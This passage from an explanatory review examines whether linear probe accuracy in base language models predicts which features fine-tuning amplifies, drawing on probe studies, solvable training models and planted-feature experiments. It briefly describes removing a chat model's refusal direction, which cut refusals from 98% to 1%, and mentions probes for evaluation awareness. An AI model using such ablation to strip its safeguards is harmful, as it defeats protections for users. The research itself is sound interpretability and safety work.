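# Does linear probe accuracy in a base model predict which features fine-tuning will amplify?

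## What the forecast claims and how it could be checked

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of general text, which produces a base model that does little besides continue text. They then fine-tune the base model, training it further on a narrower dataset or with a reward, to produce a chat assistant, a reasoning model or a classifier. Full fine-tuning updates all of the network's weights.

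Researchers often find concepts in base models that nobody deliberately put there, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. A common tool for finding them is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally. One guess is that fine-tuning will probably strengthen concepts that a probe can already detect, because that seems easier than building them again. If this guess were reliable, a developer could probe a base model and know roughly what an expensive training run would do to it.

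### From labelled prompts to a probe score

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers and can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector of length one in this space. It carries a concept if activations shift along it when the concept becomes present or gets stronger. Researchers often call such a concept a feature. The dot product v·h, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, measures how far an activation h lies along a direction v.

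Take harmful requests. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, started from XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts whose makers put the same alarming words on both sides. "How can I kill a Python process?" counts as safe, "How can I kill a person?" as unsafe. Tsatsos ran each prompt through a base model, recorded the activations after one layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens. That gave 450 vectors with a label on each. The next step was to fit a logistic regression:

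p(unsafe) = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation with each coordinate rescaled to a common spread, w is a vector of learned weights, b is an offset, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fitted classifier is the linear probe. Scaled to length one, w is a direction, and the probe's output depends only on how far x lies along it. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model, which is why *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers.

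With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, a probe can fit its training prompts perfectly and still fail on new ones, so its accuracy has to be measured on held-out prompts. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, repeating this until every group had been tested. The score was the AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 across four base models.

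Testing on held-out prompts from the same collection can make a probe look more accurate than it would be on other prompts, though. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe for malicious prompts scored 99.6% on its original dataset and 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. The paper tested several such pairs of datasets and found similar drops.

A score of 0.9 means little without a comparison. Belinkov (2021) makes this point about a hypothetical result of 87.8 in the review *Probing Classifiers*. The comparison might be a classifier that always picks the most common label, a probe on a network with random weights, or a control task with random labels. Tsatsos used a classifier given only the text of the prompt, which scored 0.728. A concept is linearly decodable when a probe clearly beats such a baseline on held-out data. By that standard, harmfulness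 is linearly decodable in all four models on XSTest. On a second collection of prompts, the margin over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for the weakest model it is hardly clear.

### One forecast, three predictions

The forecast is that if a concept is linearly decodable in a base model and useful for a fine-tuning task, fine-tuning on that task will amplify the direction that already carries the concept rather than build a new one.

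People who make this forecast tend to mean one of three things. The reliance prediction is that the tuned model's outputs will depend on the concept. The direction prediction is that fine-tuning will amplify the direction that represents the concept in the base model. The performance prediction is that the tuned model will do well on a task that needs the concept. Any of these can be true with or without the others.

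Amplification is only one of several ways fine-tuning might change how a model represents a concept, so the terms need strict definitions. Amplification means that after fine-tuning the concept varies more along its old direction, or affects the output more through that direction. Repurposing means that the old direction stays roughly where it was but later layers use it differently; the term appears in the title of *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025). Rotation means that the tuned model represents the concept along a direction somewhat different from the old one. If that direction has little overlap with any that carried the concept before, it counts as new. A new direction could form even when pretraining went well. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for a small idealised network,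 that fine-tuning can acquire a feature absent from pretraining while leaving the useful old ones intact.

If a probe detects harmfulness in a base model and the tuned model refuses harmful requests, that is almost no evidence that tuning amplified the direction the probe found. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and tuning did not systematically raise the probes' AUC. Weng and colleagues also measured how strongly the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process each token separately) pushed the next word towards a refusal, and how much more strongly they did so for harmful prompts. This push grew in all 18 pairs. But the comparison did not track the base model's harmfulness direction into the tuned model, so it can't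 show whether tuning amplified that direction, repurposed it or built something new. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that models encode the two at different token positions, which is a reason to expect a gap between detecting harmfulness and refusing.

Fine-tuning can also amplify a feature that the model does not rely on for the task. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) studies models of brain recordings, which may encode both a medical label and the identity of the person recorded. It reports that fine-tuning strengthened the identity axis in every model, whether or not identity helped with the task, because that axis was already large before fine-tuning.

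The best evidence on performance comes from Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took facts that pretrained models know, such as the continent of each city, and gave every continent an arbitrary animal name. Then they fine-tuned the models on some of the new pairs (Paris goes with crab) and tested them on cities left out of training (does Munich go with crab?). The more accurately a probe could decode the original answer before fine-tuning, the better the tuned model did on the held-out subjects. Across 70 relations, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. This strongly supports the performance prediction. But Mehri and Schütze did not measure any direction before and after fine-tuning, and a model could get Munich right by amplifying an existing direction or by learning a new one.

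### What to measure after training

A natural first check is to fit a direction for the concept in the base model and another in the tuned model, then compute the cosine of the angle between them. Both directions have length one, so the cosine is their dot product. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in absolute value, so even a modest overlap is unlikely to be chance.

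Researchers have not agreed on how similar two probe directions must be to count as the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracks a probe direction for whether a prompt looks like a test across the training stages of Olmo, a family of open models. Directions from the tuned stages have a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with one another. The base model's direction has a similarity to them of only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. The paper describes the base direction as distinct, then concludes that tuning stabilised a direction already present, and the numbers are consistent with both descriptions.

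The angle also needs a baseline. Tsatsos compared each base model with two descendants, a chat model and a "distilled" model (one fine-tuned on reasoning text from a stronger system), and found that the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. But 38 control directions, built from labels unrelated to safety, turned by comparable amounts under distillation. The angle also depends on how the direction is computed. Tsatsos measured a turn of 24 degrees, a cosine of about 0.91, between Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, also subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from that on harmful ones in the same two models, but found a very low cosine. They used different prompts and chose the layer and token position where the direction best controlled refusals, which probably explains the difference.

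Cosine similarity doesn't measure size, and amplification is largely a change in size, so the next step is to compute the variance of v·h along the old direction in both models, using the same prompts. Suppose safe prompts sit at −1 and unsafe ones at +1 in the base model, with a spread of 0.5 within each group, and that after tuning they sit at −3 and +3 with a spread of 1.5. The concept now moves the activations three times as far, but the AUC is unchanged because the groups overlap exactly as much as before. Probe accuracy can therefore fail to detect amplification entirely. The choice of prompts matters because fine-tuning can change features for inputs like its training data and barely change them for other inputs, an effect called feature distortion.

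A third check applies the old probe, unchanged, to the tuned model's activations. If the two classes form round clouds of equal spread and the probe direction turns by θ degrees, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation between them. AUC is related to the separation d′ (the distance between the class averages in units of the spread) by AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the tuned model's own probe has an AUC of 0.93, a turn of 30 degrees would therefore leave the old probe at about 0.90. Tsatsos found even smaller losses. The old probes' scores changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, and on the distilled models the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the angle alone predicts. Part of the turn was presumably in dimensions that do not affect the probe. Good transfer shows that the old direction still separates the classes, but it cannot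 show amplification, and a better direction may have developed alongside the old one.

To learn what the model does with the direction, one has to intervene on it, because none of these measurements shows this. Adding a direction r means replacing the activation h by h + r as the model runs. Removing it means replacing h by h − r̂(r̂·h), where r̂ is r scaled to length one, which deletes the component of h along r. Du and colleagues did both to the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which normally refused 98% of harmful prompts. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. So the direction prediction fails for refusal in this model, because the tuned model refused almost as often without the base direction.

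The cosine similarity between two directions can fail to predict whether one will steer a model as intended. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) transfers concept directions from one model family to another. In one sentiment example, a transferred direction had the intended effect on Google's Gemma model even though its cosine similarity with Gemma's own direction was negative. According to the paper, this is likely because most of Gemma's own direction had little to do with sentiment.

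Researchers can test the reliance prediction from the tuned model's outputs alone. In many training sets two features occur together, such as alarming words and harmful intent, and a model that relies on either will perform equally well. The test therefore needs inputs where the two features disagree. A tuned model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process is relying on the words. The same kind of input can also expose errors in the probe. Tsatsos's base-model probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but are benign, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. The feature labeled "harmful" is therefore partly harmful-sounding language, and a forecast that names the wrong one of these two features could be right by accident.

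### Why the forecast needs a baseline

In this hypothetical example, someone probes a base model for ten concepts, fine-tunes it to refuse harmful requests, and then checks which directions grew. The figures in this table are invented, and guessing would score 50% on every row.

| Concept (invented data) | Probe accuracy before tuning | Linearly decodable? | Amplified by tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
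| Text is in English | 99% | yes | no |
| Prompt is a question | 98% | yes | no |
| Prompt exceeds 20 words | 96% | yes | no |
| Contains an alarming word | 95% | yes | yes |
| Mentions a place | 94% | yes | no |
| Concerns computing | 93% | yes | no |
| Request is harmful | 91% | yes | yes |
| Tone is positive | 90% | yes | no |
| Concerns a crime | 89% | yes | yes |
| Number of words is even | 51% | no | no |

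Decodability barely helped predict which concepts would grow, because nine of the ten were decodable beforehand. Three of those nine grew (33%), compared with three of all ten (30%). A write-up could truthfully lead with the fact that every amplified concept was decodable, but the rule "decodable concepts get amplified" is right for only four of the ten concepts, while "nothing gets amplified" is right for seven.

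Real networks may resemble this table more than one would like. Alain and Bengio found that the error of their probes on handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network with random weights. Weng and colleagues could decode harmfulness from the base models they studied, so they could not have predicted which pair would change most just by checking whether it was decodable. Some concepts are harder to decode than others. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) finds that toxicity is decodable from the early layers of two small models, while sentiment and truthfulness are less decodable in the smaller one.

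The forecast can avoid this problem by using the size of the score, since a pass/fail result can't distinguish between features that all pass. However, accuracy scores bunch up near the top. By the formula above, a probe with an AUC of about 0.97 can lose a third of its separation and still keep about 85% of its lead over chance. Finer measures exist, such as minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. But plain accuracy can work when the cases differ enough. Mehri and Schütze subtracted the score of a classifier that always gives the most common answer, and their 70 relations still varied enough for the remaining accuracy to track performance closely, even after they controlled for how well the model recalled each fact and how many answers it had to choose from.

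## What the mathematics of gradient descent predicts

Gradient descent trains a neural network by measuring its error on some examples, then adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The size of the numbers passing through a weight affects how much that weight changes, but doesn't affect probe accuracy. In very small networks, the equations of training have exact solutions, which show how much the size of these numbers matters for learning.

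### Two features with the same probe score

Suppose a base model represents two features, z₁ and z₂, along perpendicular directions in its activation space. Each feature is either +1 or −1. Feature i contributes aᵢzᵢ along its direction, where the feature scale aᵢ is how strongly the activations vary with the feature. The fine-tuning label y is also +1 or −1, and for now both features always equal it.

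Fine-tuning adjusts two numbers per feature. The gain gᵢ stretches the feature along its existing direction and starts at 1, so a final gain above 1 is amplification in the strict sense. The head weight wᵢ passes the feature on to the output and starts at 0. The output is:

f = w₁g₁a₁z₁ + w₂g₂a₂z₂

Take the loss to be ½(y − f)², averaged over the examples, and let gradient descent run in very small steps. Since both features equal the label, the remaining error is ε = 1 − (w₁g₁a₁ + w₂g₂a₂), and the weights change at these rates:

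dwᵢ/dt = ε aᵢ gᵢ and dgᵢ/dt = ε aᵢ wᵢ

Every rate contains the same ε, so it is easier to measure progress by T, the training error integrated over time. In terms of T the equations become dwᵢ/dT = aᵢgᵢ and dgᵢ/dT = aᵢwᵢ. Each quantity is the other's derivative, up to the factor aᵢ, and the starting values are 0 and 1. The solution is:

wᵢ = sinh(aᵢT) and gᵢ = cosh(aᵢT)

Here sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 and cosh(x) = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. Feature i therefore contributes aᵢwᵢgᵢ = (aᵢ/2)·sinh(2aᵢT) to the output, and training stops when the two contributions add up to 1. With scales of 3 and 0.3, this happens at T ≈ 0.103.

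| | Large feature | Small feature |
|---|---|---|
| Scale before fine-tuning | 3 | 0.3 |
| Probe accuracy before fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| Final head weight | 0.315 | 0.031 |
| Final gain | 1.048 | 1.0005 |
| Share of the output | 99.1% | 0.9% |

Both probes have perfect accuracy, because a threshold at zero separates +3 from −3 and +0.3 from −0.3. But the large feature ends up supplying nearly all of the output, and its gain grows about a hundred times as much as the small one's. The features differ in scale by a factor of ten, and the growth is roughly proportional to the square of the scale, since cosh(x) ≈ 1 + x²/2 for small x.

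The gain of 1.048 is small partly because squared error lets training stop once the output reaches 1. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, so T keeps growing. When the output reaches 5, a confidence of about 99.3%, the large feature's gain is 1.49 and the small one's is 1.005.

The reliance prediction holds here because of the difference in scale between the features, and amplification adds almost nothing to the imbalance in the output. If the gains stayed frozen at 1 and only the head weights could change, the large feature would still supply 99.0% of the output.

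If we remove the large feature and fine-tune on the small one alone, the small feature's gain ends at 1.97, nearly double. Its label and perfect probe score are the same as before, but there is no longer a larger feature to reduce the error first. Even a perfectly accurate probe for the small feature can't show whether such a feature is present. To predict the gain, one would have to measure the scale of every feature that could reduce the same error.

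Real activations are noisy, so a probe's score depends on the separation d′, which measures distance in units of the spread. Gradient descent responds to the distance itself. A probe can therefore easily read a small-scale feature if its noise is smaller still. Rescaling the coordinates before fitting the probe, as Tsatsos did, also discards some information about scale. Variance along the direction is a more relevant measurement and can be computed from the same saved activations. The brain-recording models of *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* are consistent with this account, since the axis that grew in all of them was already large.

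### When the large feature is sometimes wrong

So far both features have predicted the label equally well. Suppose instead that the large feature agrees with the label only 90% of the time. Its correlation with the label is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the small feature's is still 1. A probe would be 90% accurate on the large feature's direction and 100% accurate on the small one's.

At first, gradient descent increases the weight on the large feature eight times as fast as the weight on the small one, even though the large feature is less reliable. The output is zero at the first step, so the gradient on each head weight is the feature's scale times its correlation with the label. That gives 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for the large feature and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the small one.

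Which feature the model follows when the two disagree depends on how long training lasts. In a numerical solution of the equations, the large feature gets most of the way to its peak contribution of about 0.8 in roughly a quarter of a unit of time. The small feature takes about ten units, some forty times as long, to outweigh the large one on examples where they disagree. Until then, the model follows the wrong feature on those examples.

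If training continues until the error is zero, the result reverses. The small feature must then supply the whole output, so its gain climbs to 1.97, the value it reached alone. The large feature's gain rises to about 1.03 early on, then falls back to 1 as its head weight returns to zero. Which feature is amplified more therefore depends on when training stops, so a forecast about amplification has to include the stopping point.

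The reversal also requires examples on which the features disagree. If the fine-tuning set contains none, the large feature predicts every training label correctly and the first calculation applies. Experiments that plant two features in the training data vary how often they disagree.

### Lazy and rich training

In the same equations, a model can learn a task almost entirely through the head or by also amplifying its features, depending on the feature scales. If both scales are ten times larger, at 30 and 3, the larger feature's gain ends at 1.0005, because with activations this large a tiny head weight is enough to fit the labels. If both are ten times smaller than the original, at 0.3 and 0.03, the larger feature's gain ends at 1.96. Probe accuracy is 100% in every case.

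Researchers call training lazy when the features stay nearly fixed and the network learns by changing how it combines them, and rich when the features themselves change. A lazy network behaves much like a kernel machine, a classical method that compares a new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. Small initial weights tend to produce rich training, and an imbalance between the weights of different layers can too.

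Lazy and rich training also lead to different solutions. A modern network usually has more weights than it needs, so many settings fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent converges to one of them. In simple models, lazy training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which spreads the prediction across many features, while rich training finds roughly the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which relies on a few.

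If fine-tuning is lazy, a decodable feature may well drive the tuned model's output while its direction and scale hardly change. This is closer to repurposing the feature than to amplifying it along its old direction. If fine-tuning is rich, features grow, but which ones grow depends on their scale and on the features they compete with.

### When the solution doesn't depend on pretraining

The example above takes the scales set by pretraining as given. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, ICML 2026) models both pretraining and fine-tuning. It studies diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own channel. The network multiplies each coordinate by a first-layer weight and then a second-layer weight, and adds up the results. Each channel has a positive and a negative path, so its overall coefficient can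 start at zero. Pretraining fits one task to zero error, and fine-tuning then fits a second.

Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the experimenters replace the first-layer weights of the positive and negative paths with the sum of the two, and they set every second-layer weight to a chosen value γ. The network's output is therefore zero when fine-tuning starts, but its first layer still holds the result of pretraining.

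Two further numbers describe the weights before pretraining. The absolute scale c is the sum of the squared first-layer and second-layer weights in a path. The relative scale λ is the squared first-layer weight minus the squared second-layer weight, divided by c. It ranges from −1, when the first-layer weight starts at zero, to +1, when the second-layer weight starts at zero.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper states which solution fine-tuning reaches. Let b be the coefficient that a channel had after pretraining and β its coefficient after fine-tuning. Among all the coefficients that fit the fine-tuning data, gradient descent finds those with the smallest total penalty, where each channel's penalty is:

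q(β) = (√k/4) · [1 − √(1 + 4β²/k) + (2β/√k) · arcsinh(2β/√k)]

√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + b²/c²)) + γ²

Pretraining affects fine-tuning only through b. A channel with a large b has a large k and therefore a small penalty, so fine-tuning is biased toward channels that pretraining has already used.

In the paper's baseline simulations (c = 0.001, λ = 0, γ = 0), the channels that pretraining uses have coefficients of magnitude about 3.16. The penalty for a fine-tuned coefficient of 1 is 0.078 in a used channel and 2.95 in an unused one, about 38 times as much, so pretraining has a strong influence in this setting. Raising γ to 10 reduces the ratio to 1.06, and setting λ to −0.99 instead reduces it to 3.3.

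Anguita and colleagues sort the possibilities into four regimes. The first three are limits, and the fourth lies between them.

| Regime | How to reach it | What fine-tuning minimises | Does pretraining matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Rich, pretraining-independent | λ near −1, γ near 0 | sum of \|β\| | no |
| II. Lazy, pretraining-dependent | c near 0, λ near 1 | sum of β²/\|b\| | yes, strongly |
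| III. Lazy, pretraining-independent | very large c or γ | sum of β² | no |
| IV. Rich, pretraining-dependent | intermediate values | something between the others | yes, partly |

In regimes I and III, the fine-tuned coefficients do not depend on what the network learned in pretraining, so no measurement of the pretrained features could predict which ones the tuned model would use.

Probe accuracy would predict no better in regimes II and IV. In a diagonal network each channel's activation is its input coordinate times a constant, so a linear probe can recover every coordinate with 100% accuracy, whether or not pretraining used it. Probe accuracy is therefore the same for every feature, even though the penalty for using some features is 38 times as large as for others.

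The independence in Regime I is somewhat suspect because it results partly from the reset. If the first layer starts at exactly zero (λ = −1), the positive and negative paths of a channel learn first-layer weights of equal size and opposite sign. Adding the two together then gives zero, which erases what pretraining stored. Nobody does this to a real language model before fine-tuning it. Regime III is more robust, since it arises whenever the starting weights are large enough to outweigh what pretraining added.

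The paper also proves a limit on how well a network can combine the advantages of the different regimes. The limit applies to two exponents, which describe how the penalty changes with β and with the pretrained coefficient b. The first, the ℓ-order, is 1 when training favours using few features and 2 when it doesn't. The second, pretraining dependence (PD), is −1 when doubling b halves the penalty and 0 when b makes no difference. The ℓ-order lies between 1 and 2, PD lies between −1 and 0, and their sum lies between 1 and 2 (Proposition 5.1).

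The proof uses the fact that b affects the penalty only through k. Differentiating the formula for q then gives PD = κ(1 − ℓ-order)/2, where κ measures how strongly k responds to b and is always between 0 and 2. If the ℓ-order is 1, PD must be 0, and if PD is −1, the ℓ-order must be 2. So a network cannot be both maximally selective about its features and maximally guided by pretraining. This is a problem for the forecast, because features change most in rich training, and pretraining has the least influence when training is purely rich.

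The regime that generalises best depends on how the two tasks' features overlap. Anguita and colleagues calculated the error on new data with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. They also trained diagonal networks, and the errors matched the calculation. Regime II does best when the two tasks use exactly the same features, and a setting close to regime I does best when they share none. Regime IV does best when fine-tuning needs only a subset of the pretrained features, which is probably the closest of the three cases to turning a general language model into a specialised one. When pretraining had too little data, the relative scale λ made almost no difference, because there was too little pretrained signal to reuse.

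The theory extends earlier work by one of its authors, *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023), which analysed diagonal linear networks and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs). Lippl and Lindsey found that pretraining followed by fine-tuning favours both reusing features and using few of them. In one regime, which they called nested feature selection, the tuned network relies on a small subset of the features it learned in pretraining. Rescaling the weights after pretraining can produce this regime, and improves performance when it does.

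Taken alone, that paper is encouraging for forecasting from pretrained features. But its analysis of diagonal networks covers only vanishingly small initial weights with λ and γ at zero, where the ℓ-order and PD always sum to exactly 1. Anguita and colleagues vary all three settings and find that even with tiny initial weights, λ can fundamentally change the outcome. The earlier analysis does not include Regime III.

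### Checks on larger networks

To test the theory outside diagonal networks, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the remaining two. They repeated this with fifty random choices of classes. Shrinking the initial weights of the early layers, which corresponds to a negative λ, improved accuracy after fine-tuning. Individual settings did not always rank in the expected order, though the paper reports that these inconsistencies were not statistically significant. Increasing the scale of all the weights hurt accuracy. Shrinking the output layer after pretraining helped at intermediate numbers of training examples.

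They then measured how many dimensions the networks' activations occupied before and after fine-tuning, and how many of those dimensions were shared. With the helpful settings, fine-tuning compressed the final layer's activations into fewer dimensions, nearly all of which they had occupied before. This matches the prediction for regime IV and is the most direct evidence here on the direction prediction. It suggests that in this regime fine-tuning selects from existing directions and builds few new ones. But the measurement covers the activations as a whole, so it doesn't identify which features survived, and nobody probed for those features before fine-tuning.

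The benefit of small early layers persisted with a 60-40 split of the classes and with fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, a less similar task. The researchers also pretrained a one-hidden-layer Transformer, the architecture behind language models, on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, like hours on a clock. The model learned to add and multiply with three moduli and was then fine-tuned on nine. Smaller initial embedding weights generally gave lower error. Moduli that shared no prime factors with the pretraining ones were noticeably harder, as expected if the tuned model was reusing what it could from pretraining.

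These experiments support the claim that initial weight scales affect how well fine-tuning works, but they don't establish which regime a given language model is in. The ResNet experiments didn't control how many features the tasks needed or shared, and real networks have no exact counterpart of λ. There is also no simple way to work out a base model's regime from a probe score.

### A theory in which fine-tuning only strengthens features

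A different line of theory supports the forecast much more strongly. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) try to explain why image classifiers do better after pretraining on detailed labels, such as "poodle" or "Persian cat", than on coarse ones, such as "dog" or "cat". They argue, in part, that fine-tuning can only strengthen the features a network has learned well.

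The effect is real and fairly large. In their earlier preprint, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) pretrained a vision model on ImageNet21k, a large image collection, and fine-tuned it on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet1k. Pretraining with all 21,843 detailed labels gave 82.51% accuracy. Grouping the same images into 38 broad classes gave 72.75%, below the 77.91% from training on ImageNet1k alone.

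The theory explains this with a simplified model in which every image is a set of patches. Some patches carry a feature common to the whole class (say, the shape of a cat's ears), some carry a feature specific to the breed, and the rest are noise. A few hard images lack the common feature. With k breeds per class, each breed's feature appears about 1/k as often as the common one. If the training labels are only "cat" and "dog", the units that detect breed features grow about 1/k as fast and barely respond by the end of training, so the network fails on hard images. If the labels name the breeds, both kinds of feature occur equally often within each breed, the units for both grow, and the network can classify the hard images too.

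Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 prove these two results for pretraining. The claim about fine-tuning, made in a remark in the appendix, is that further training on coarse labels "will not degrade the feature extractor's response to any true feature" and that the detector units keep growing in their original directions. Hong and colleagues write down the weight updates, which are positive multiples of the feature plus some noise, and argue that the earlier proof would carry over. They omit the rigorous proof because they consider it almost a repetition, so the claim is plausible but only sketched.

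It also depends on strong assumptions:

- The pretraining and fine-tuning images come from the same distribution, and the labels follow the same rule at a different level of detail, without errors.
- All features are perpendicular and have the same size in the input.
- The network has two layers, and its output weights stay frozen at 1 throughout.

Under these conditions, it would be surprising if fine-tuning weakened a useful feature. Each feature always points to the right class, so suppressing it would not reduce the error. Because the output weights are fixed, training can reduce the error only by changing the features, mostly by making them larger.

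This explains most of the apparent conflict with the four regimes. Anguita and colleagues reset the output weights and let them train, and they allow the second task to need different features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* drops another assumption, because its small network learns a feature during fine-tuning that it didn't learn during pretraining. Fine-tuning that only strengthens existing features is therefore a special case.

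Even in that special case, the claim concerns features that pretraining has learned well, meaning that the detector units respond to them strongly. A breed feature in the coarsely trained network produces a tiny response, but a probe might still read it if the noise is small enough. The paper doesn't examine probes, but one that succeeded would have high accuracy on a feature that counts as barely learned under the theory.

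### What the solvable models leave out

The two-feature example and diagonal networks leave out rotation, which is their most serious omission for predicting direction. Both give each feature its own channel, so training can stretch or shrink a feature but never turn it. They can predict which direction grows, but because they assume that directions stay fixed, they are no evidence that real fine-tuning preserves directions. In real models, the measured directions do turn. Even dense linear networks, whose weights can mix coordinates, behave in ways these models miss. Anguita and colleagues, for example, note earlier theory in which full fine-tuning helps on familiar inputs and may hurt on unfamiliar ones.

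A two-layer network also lacks the depth of a language model, which has dozens of layers after the one a researcher probes. During fine-tuning, any of these later layers may stop using a feature that earlier layers still compute, or start using it for a different purpose. Fine-tuning could also make a feature matter more through attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer moves information between tokens. Attention could copy the feature to the token where the model produces its answer, without changing its scale at the token where the probe found it.

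Then there is the output layer. In the two-feature example the head weights start at zero, and in the four-regime theory the experimenters reset them. A language model usually keeps the output layer it learned in pretraining, which already turns some directions into words. The two-feature equations are easy to solve with a head weight that starts at w₀ instead of 0:

w = w₀·cosh(aT) + sinh(aT) and g = cosh(aT) + w₀·sinh(aT)

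If w₀ is negative, so that the pretrained head gives the feature the wrong sign for the new task, the gain shrinks at first. For a single feature with a scale of 3 and w₀ = −0.5, the gain falls to 0.87, rises again once the head weight changes sign, and ends at 0.94. A probe would have scored 100% before fine-tuning, and the tuned network fits every label using this feature alone, so the predictions about reliance and performance are correct. The prediction of amplification is wrong, because the feature ends up smaller than it started and moves the output by 1 instead of 1.5.

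Developers mostly fine-tune language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. This makes the steps for different weights roughly equal, which cancels much of the large feature's advantage. In an idealised version where every weight moves at the same speed, both gains in the two-feature example end at 1.24, so scale no longer predicts which feature fine-tuning amplifies. The large feature still supplies 91% of the output because it is ten times the size.

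Real features spread across many weights, so Adam will not cancel the effects of scale this completely. When Anguita and colleagues switched their ResNet to Adam, small early layers still helped, but slightly less, which suggests that adaptive steps reduce the effects of scale without removing them. That experiment measured accuracy on two image classes, so it doesn't show how much scale matters for individual features in a language model.

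## Experiments that plant two competing features

In small solvable networks, when two features both predict the label, the one with the larger scale usually dominates the output. To find out whether language models behave similarly, researchers can fine-tune a model on data written so that two known features compete, then check which one the model follows. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct experiment of this kind in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They tested the reliance prediction by checking whether a measurement on the pretrained model can forecast which feature the tuned model will use. Their four pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, date from 2018 to 2020 and are much smaller than current ones.

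A failure of BERT prompted these experiments. BERT fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another tends to answer yes whenever the two sentences share their words. For example, it will accept that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". In the training data, the answer was yes for 90% of the examples with this kind of overlap, so the shortcut usually worked. But other researchers had shown that a probe could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy. In this case, high probe accuracy did not mean that the fine-tuned model would use the information.

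Lovering and colleagues suspected that BERT could detect word overlap much more easily than it could detect who did what to whom. If so, a forecast would need to compare how easily the model can detect each feature, not just establish that it can detect both.

### Two features and four kinds of sentence

The experiment uses tasks with two labels. A target feature t always determines the label. A spurious feature s often occurs with t in the training data but doesn't determine the label. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular.

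Every sentence then falls into one of four groups, which the paper calls partitions:

| Partition | Verb agrees with subject (t) | Noun before verb is singular (s) | Correct label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | yes | yes | grammatical | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. |
| neither | no | no | ungrammatical | The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. |
| s-only | no | yes | ungrammatical | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
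| t-only | yes | no | grammatical | The piano teachers of the lawyers wound the handyman. |

Suppose half the training sentences are "both" and half are "neither". A model can then label every one correctly by checking agreement, or by checking whether the nearest noun is singular. Only s-only sentences provide evidence against the second rule, so the amount of evidence is measured by the s-only rate, the share of training examples that are s-only. Lovering and colleagues used rates of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. After training, they tested the model on new s-only sentences. A model that follows the spurious rule gets nearly all of these wrong.

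They left t-only sentences out of the training data, reasoning that in real datasets the shortcut is the feature that tends to appear alone. As a result, all their training sets also fit a third rule, under which a sentence is grammatical only if it has both features. A model that learned this rule would get the s-only sentences right without having learned to rely on agreement alone. Only t-only test sentences can reveal this, and for some kinds of grammar they are impossible to write. For example, "ever" needs a negative or similar context, so any correct sentence containing it also contains a giveaway such as "no".

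### Measuring extractability in bits

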